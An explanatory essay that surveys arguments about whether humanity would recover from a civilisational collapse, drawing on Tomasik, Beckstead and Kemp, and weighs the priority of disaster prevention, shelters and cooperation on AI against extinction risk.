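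If Mokyr is right, libraries may not be enough for recovery. Beckstead points out that scientists learn much of their craft from other scientists and never write it down. A disaster that hit the few regions where most innovative research takes place could therefore stall science for decades, or end it.

Tomasik expects technology to return more reliably than democracy. Rival groups have to keep up with each other's weapons, and a dictatorship can do that too.

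### Why cooperative institutions might return

Societies with fairer institutions may do better in the long run, which is one reason for optimism. Tomasik cites *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish inclusive institutions, which give many people a part in government, from extractive ones, which let a small group exploit everyone else. Inclusive institutions leave room for new ideas, so growth can continue, whereas extractive institutions can produce growth only while a country is far behind the most advanced technology and can copy it.

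Small differences in growth add up. If two societies start equally rich, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1%, the first will be 2.7 times as rich after a century.

But this advantage might come too late after a collapse. Survivors with old engineering textbooks could spend generations copying the inventions in them, and on this theory a warlord's state can do that too. If it conquered its inclusive neighbours before they ran out of old inventions to revive, they would never reach the stage where they pull ahead.

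Tomasik also cites as evidence the long decline in violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker described in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker traced this decline through several changes, including the rise of the first governments, the reduction of slavery and torture, and the absence of war between great powers since 1945. If these changes came from forces that operate in any developing society, survivors of a collapse might repeat them.

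Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, disputes the first part of this account. Pinker estimated that 15% of people in the Old Stone Age died violently. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes a 2013 survey of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites of that period, which found only one case of mass conflict. The survey suggests that war became common only later, though it does not rule out frequent murders.

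If the first governments reduced violence, a collapse would bring violence back until new governments formed. If they made war more common, as Kemp believes, the recovery might be the most violent period.

### Why they might not return

Survivors could understand the benefits of cooperation and still fail to cooperate. Suppose two towns each get 4 units if both keep their roads open for trade and 2 if both block them. If only one keeps its roads open, the other raids it and gets 3, leaving the open town with 0. A town should keep its roads open only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

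Both outcomes are stable, and which one the towns reach depends on what they expect of each other. A shared memory of courts, markets and kept promises could be enough for them to trust each other. If they remember being robbed in the first winter, they could block the roads for generations, even though open roads would make both towns richer.

Tomasik gives similar reasons for thinking that the future is not fixed. Institutions allow some deals that clever people could not otherwise reach, and people who value compromise for its own sake have more reason to keep their word. Individuals can also matter, and he cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped avert an accidental nuclear war. Tomasik estimates that there is well over a one-in-three chance that present actions will decide whether rivals compromise over AGI.

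A catastrophe that destroyed modern society would therefore be, in his words, a "roll of the dice". He thinks the present is unusually humane by historical standards, so the society that followed could easily be worse. Beckstead similarly worries that an authoritarian regime might take power during a long recovery, and that advanced technology might then make its rule permanent.

Some institutions last for centuries without being the most competitive. Assadi cites certain constitutions and many features of world religions. But he suggests that rapid technological change now protects such practices, because no set of institutions has time to drive out the others before new inventions change what works. A recovery that took 20,000 years would remove much of this protection. Competition might then make the survivors' societies more alike, but the practices that spread could be those that win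 wars, whether or not they help people keep promises.

### Kemp's case that collapse freed people

The argument so far depends on collapse destroying something worth having, which Kemp (2025) disputes for much of the past in *Goliath's Curse*. He calls most early states and empires "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. Historians know these societies mainly from palaces, monuments and official records, so accounts of their fall usually come from the people who lost most.

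Old Kingdom Egypt is one of his examples. The governor Ankhtifi had an inscription in his tomb claiming that starving people ate their own children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict from this period but little evidence of mass starvation. They have also found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more numerous. A collection of poems about the collapse complains at length that servants now spoke freely and that poor men owned beds.

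Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths of mothers in childbirth were 30% lower than under the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre, infant mortality was 24% lower and extreme poverty had fallen by almost 20%. Most measures improved even relative to neighbouring countries, although school enrolment and adult literacy fell.

This is a good reason to doubt that any government is better than none. But Barre's rule is a low standard, and comparing the 1980s with the 2000s leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed perhaps 200,000 people or more. Somalis also had foreign aid, mobile phones and medicines from countries that had not collapsed.

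Skeletons give a longer record. According to Wismayer, people in the western Roman Empire ended up eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. Survivors could have grown taller because they paid less tax or because fewer people shared the land. Under the second explanation, the collapse would have benefited only those who survived it.

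In Kemp's account, three conditions let rulers dominate: wealth that is easy to seize, such as stored grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that people cannot easily leave. A collapse helps ordinary people when it weakens these conditions. A family that can leave and farm elsewhere, like Domar's peasants, can refuse a bad deal.

The gains may not last, because Goliaths have tended to return in stronger forms. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse*, a review of the book, adds that an empire is usually bloodiest while it is forming and expanding. Recovery can also be slow. When Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BCE, it lost its script, Linear B, as The Tyee (2025) notes in another review. Greeks went without writing for about four centuries. Wismayer reports the view that the collapse prepared the way for Athenian democracy, but democracy came some seven centuries later,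 after much else had happened.

### Why a modern collapse would be different

Kemp does not expect the next collapse to free anyone. Around 90% of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, and many could go on growing food after the empire collapsed. More than half the world's people now live in cities, and few of them could support themselves if trade and power supplies stopped. The average European also uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, counting fuel and electricity as well as food, compared with about 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in the last ice age.

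States also cover almost all habitable land, so there are few places to escape to. They have weapons that earlier rulers lacked, including about 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads. Kemp compares modern society to someone climbing a ladder whose lower rungs have gone, so a fall from higher up does more damage.

Where people survived would affect what they rebuilt. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on seven kinds of global disaster, found that no place would be resilient to all of them, though Australia did well in the widest range. The most common advantages were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, decentralisation, and good government, which the review associates with democracy and low inequality. If survival does favour such places, the dice in Tomasik's metaphor would be loaded towards better institutions. But even Australia would depend on continued trade and cooperation with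 other countries, and a surviving democracy might not remain democratic through years of rationing.

Tomasik also raises the hopeful possibility that survivors with little oil or mineral wealth would become more democratic, since some political scientists think such wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power. He notes that other scholars dispute this, and some find that resources have the opposite effect.

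### How much lesser disasters matter for the long run

People who value humanity's long-term future have a reason to prevent disasters that would leave survivors, because humanity might not recover from them. Beckstead argues that disasters killing hundreds of millions of people are far more likely than extinction, so even a modest chance that humanity never fully recovers makes them about as important. He was responding to some of these people, who had argued that only extinction matters much because humanity would eventually recover from anything else.

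The argument can be put in numbers. Let L be the chance of a huge disaster that leaves survivors, and E the chance of extinction. If survivors have a probability f of never recovering their potential, the two dangers contribute equally when Lf = E, or

f = E/L.

The 2008 survey that Tomasik cites gives median estimates of the chance of more than a billion deaths before 2100 and the chance of extinction before 2100. Subtracting the second from the first gives a rough value for L.

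| Disaster | More than a billion deaths | Extinction | E/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 100% |

Beckstead thought recovery significantly more likely than not but gave no figure. If recovery had a 10% chance of failing, lesser natural pandemics would matter about ten times as much as those that caused extinction, and lesser nuclear wars would matter nearly as much as a war that killed everyone. For engineered pandemics, extinction would be the larger concern. These comparisons rest on guesses from one old survey, and Beckstead's category also includes disasters with fewer than a billion deaths, which would raise L.

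There is little historical evidence about f. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed less than about 5% of the world's people. The Black Death killed a much larger share, and Colin Rust, a reader of the essay, pointed out that it seemed to speed up social progress in western Europe. Beckstead answered that the Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it cannot show whether that progress would survive a similar shock. He compared humanity to a sapling whose caretaker has never grown one and has to guess whether it could survive losing 40% of its branches.

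Beckstead also considered whether a disaster might help by serving as a warning. He thought the lesson would be too narrow, since the 1918 influenza encouraged people to prepare for pandemics but not for nuclear war. Another reader, Soeren Mindermann, replied that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate better in general. Beckstead doubted it, because terrible wars have not made countries noticeably better at cooperating on climate change.

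### Tomasik's change of mind

People who care only about reducing suffering may not count extinction as a loss, because they worry that humans will settle space and create suffering on a vast scale. In 2013 Tomasik thought that preventing disasters might still be good by their standards, because disasters could lead to war and a reckless race for AGI, which would make the future worse if humans did settle space.

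In July 2015 he added a note that he had become less hopeful. Some dangers, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, seemed to have a significant chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. Preventing them would sometimes avoid a worse future, but would sometimes preserve a future full of suffering. He therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks from causes other than AI. He made an exception for AI because an AI that killed everyone would probably settle space anyway.

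The table illustrates his reasoning. Let g be the fraction by which a disaster would increase future suffering if humans survived it. Preventing the disaster reduces expected suffering only if Lg is greater than E, so g must exceed E/L, which is shown in the last column.

Suppose a disaster with a billion deaths would raise the chance of a reckless race by 10 percentage points, and such a race would double future suffering. Then g is 10%. At this value, preventing natural pandemics reduces suffering, preventing nuclear war narrowly fails to, and preventing engineered pandemics clearly fails to. But Tomasik had guessed that a race could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse. That gives a g of 1% to 100%, too wide a range to settle the question.

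Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, considered a wider range of values and reached a more favourable conclusion. They argued that efforts to prevent extinction do more good than harm in expectation, partly because another species or an alien civilisation might replace humans, so extinction would not guarantee an empty universe. This possibility lowers the value of g at which prevention reduces suffering. Like Beckstead, they also counted the long-term harm from disasters that stop short of extinction.

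Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not rely on the popular argument that survival keeps humanity's options open by letting wiser people decide later whether to settle space. They considered it weak. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explains that if people are on course to create enormous suffering, something has already gone wrong with their decisions, so nobody should count on them to stop. It recommends some work on making the future better if humanity survives, and explicitly rejects trying to make extinction more likely. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* raises further uncertainties in reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, so their positive verdict on reducing extinction risk remains disputed.

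Even in his most pessimistic case, Tomasik kept to his rule against supporting catastrophes that so many people want to prevent. He also thought that going against such strong wishes would be an inefficient way to achieve anything. He would still oppose disasters whenever doing so took very few resources, and would look for other projects that everyone could support.

This rule follows from the logic of compromise as well as from common decency. A faction that welcomed disasters would threaten what almost everyone else values most, giving others a strong reason to fight it and no reason to help it. If it instead left prevention efforts alone, it could offer that restraint in exchange for help with its own goals, such as reducing wild-animal suffering.

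### Vaccines, grain stores and bunkers

Tomasik's original argument supports only some kinds of protection against disasters. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides protection into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. For an engineered virus, these might be laboratory security, vaccines, and remote shelters with stored food.

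Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it becomes global. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 2%, and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. The table shows the effect of a new measure that halves the chance of failure in one layer.

| Measure | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
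|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
| Better prevention | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better response | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better resilience | 2% | 0.05% |

Someone who wants only to prevent extinction should value all three improvements equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend substantial amounts on each.

But shelters only make it more likely that somebody survives the chaos, war and reckless competition that Tomasik feared. They don't prevent these things. People who think human survival is likely to spread suffering would not see this as a benefit. Tomasik adds that shelters could make leaders less careful, because a disaster would seem less final.

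Those who value survival have a strong reply to this last point, because shelters in the example halve the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. They would therefore increase the total risk of extinction only if they made such catastrophes more than twice as likely, and it seems unlikely that a few bunkers would make anyone that reckless. A better objection is that building more shelters may not help much in practice. Beckstead had studied shelters and found limited scope for improving humanity's chances, partly because many people would already survive in other ways. Shulman agreed that refuges were already well funded for other reasons.

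Tomasik makes an exception for recovery measures that substantially help to keep society stable after a disaster short of extinction. A large grain store, for example, could raise the food supply enough for two rival groups to share it and survive, which would remove a reason to fight. A sealed bunker, by contrast, would protect the people inside without helping the groups outside to reach a deal.

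### Preventing disasters or promoting cooperation

Tomasik preferred to work on cooperation directly, even when he was more hopeful about prevention. Preventing a disaster helps compromise only if that disaster would have led to war and the war would have led to a reckless race. Working on agreements between the likely competitors involves fewer steps. In 2013 he also thought cooperation on AGI was underfunded, though this argument is weaker now that governments and large companies are negotiating about AI.

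Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) tries to estimate the value of promoting cooperation. In its example, two superpowers race to build AI, and one cares slightly more about suffering. If that power's victory would lead to an amount of suffering X and its rival's to 1.02X, and each is equally likely to win, the race gives 1.01X on average. The paper assumes that a compromise would give 1.009X, about 0.1% less, and multiplies this reduction by the chance that one person's work for a year would make the difference.

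| Input | Tomasik's value |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI | 40% |
| Humans develop strong AI within a few centuries | 20% |
| The AI carries human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations would otherwise race to build it | 10% |
| Enough work could turn the race into a compromise | 10% |
| One person's yearly share of that work | 1 in 10 billion |
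| Reduction in suffering from a compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The countries' different values carry over into their AI systems | 10% |
| Chance that the work helps, minus the chance that it harms | 65% − 35% = 30% |

The product is 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering. Tomasik estimated that people today can influence 10²⁵ years of future suffering, after discounting heavily for the chance that such a big future never happens or that they can't influence it. By this estimate, a year's work would prevent 60,000 years of suffering.

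He warned readers not to take this figure seriously as a measure of cost-effectiveness, because the inputs were "so noisy and arbitrary". One input was a discount of 10⁻¹⁰ for the implausibility that anyone could affect so many lives. Changing it to 10⁻⁵ raises the answer to 6 billion years. The last row of the table is more worrying because it can reverse the result. If work on cooperation had a 45% chance of helping and a 55% chance of doing harm, each year of work would add 20,000 years of suffering by the same calculation.

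Tomasik also made no matching calculation for prevention, so his estimate cannot show that cooperation is a better cause. He relied more on the general argument that stronger institutions and more tolerant values would help later generations handle problems nobody can foresee, and that people with almost any values can support such changes.

Cooperation and catastrophe prevention can also support each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat bad global governance as a risk factor that can weaken defences against catastrophe without itself causing extinction. In their example, if better governance cut the chance of failure in each of three layers of defence by a tenth, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall by 19% and the chance of extinction by 27%. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes will have more resources and be better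 able to coordinate when it faces a threat to its existence.
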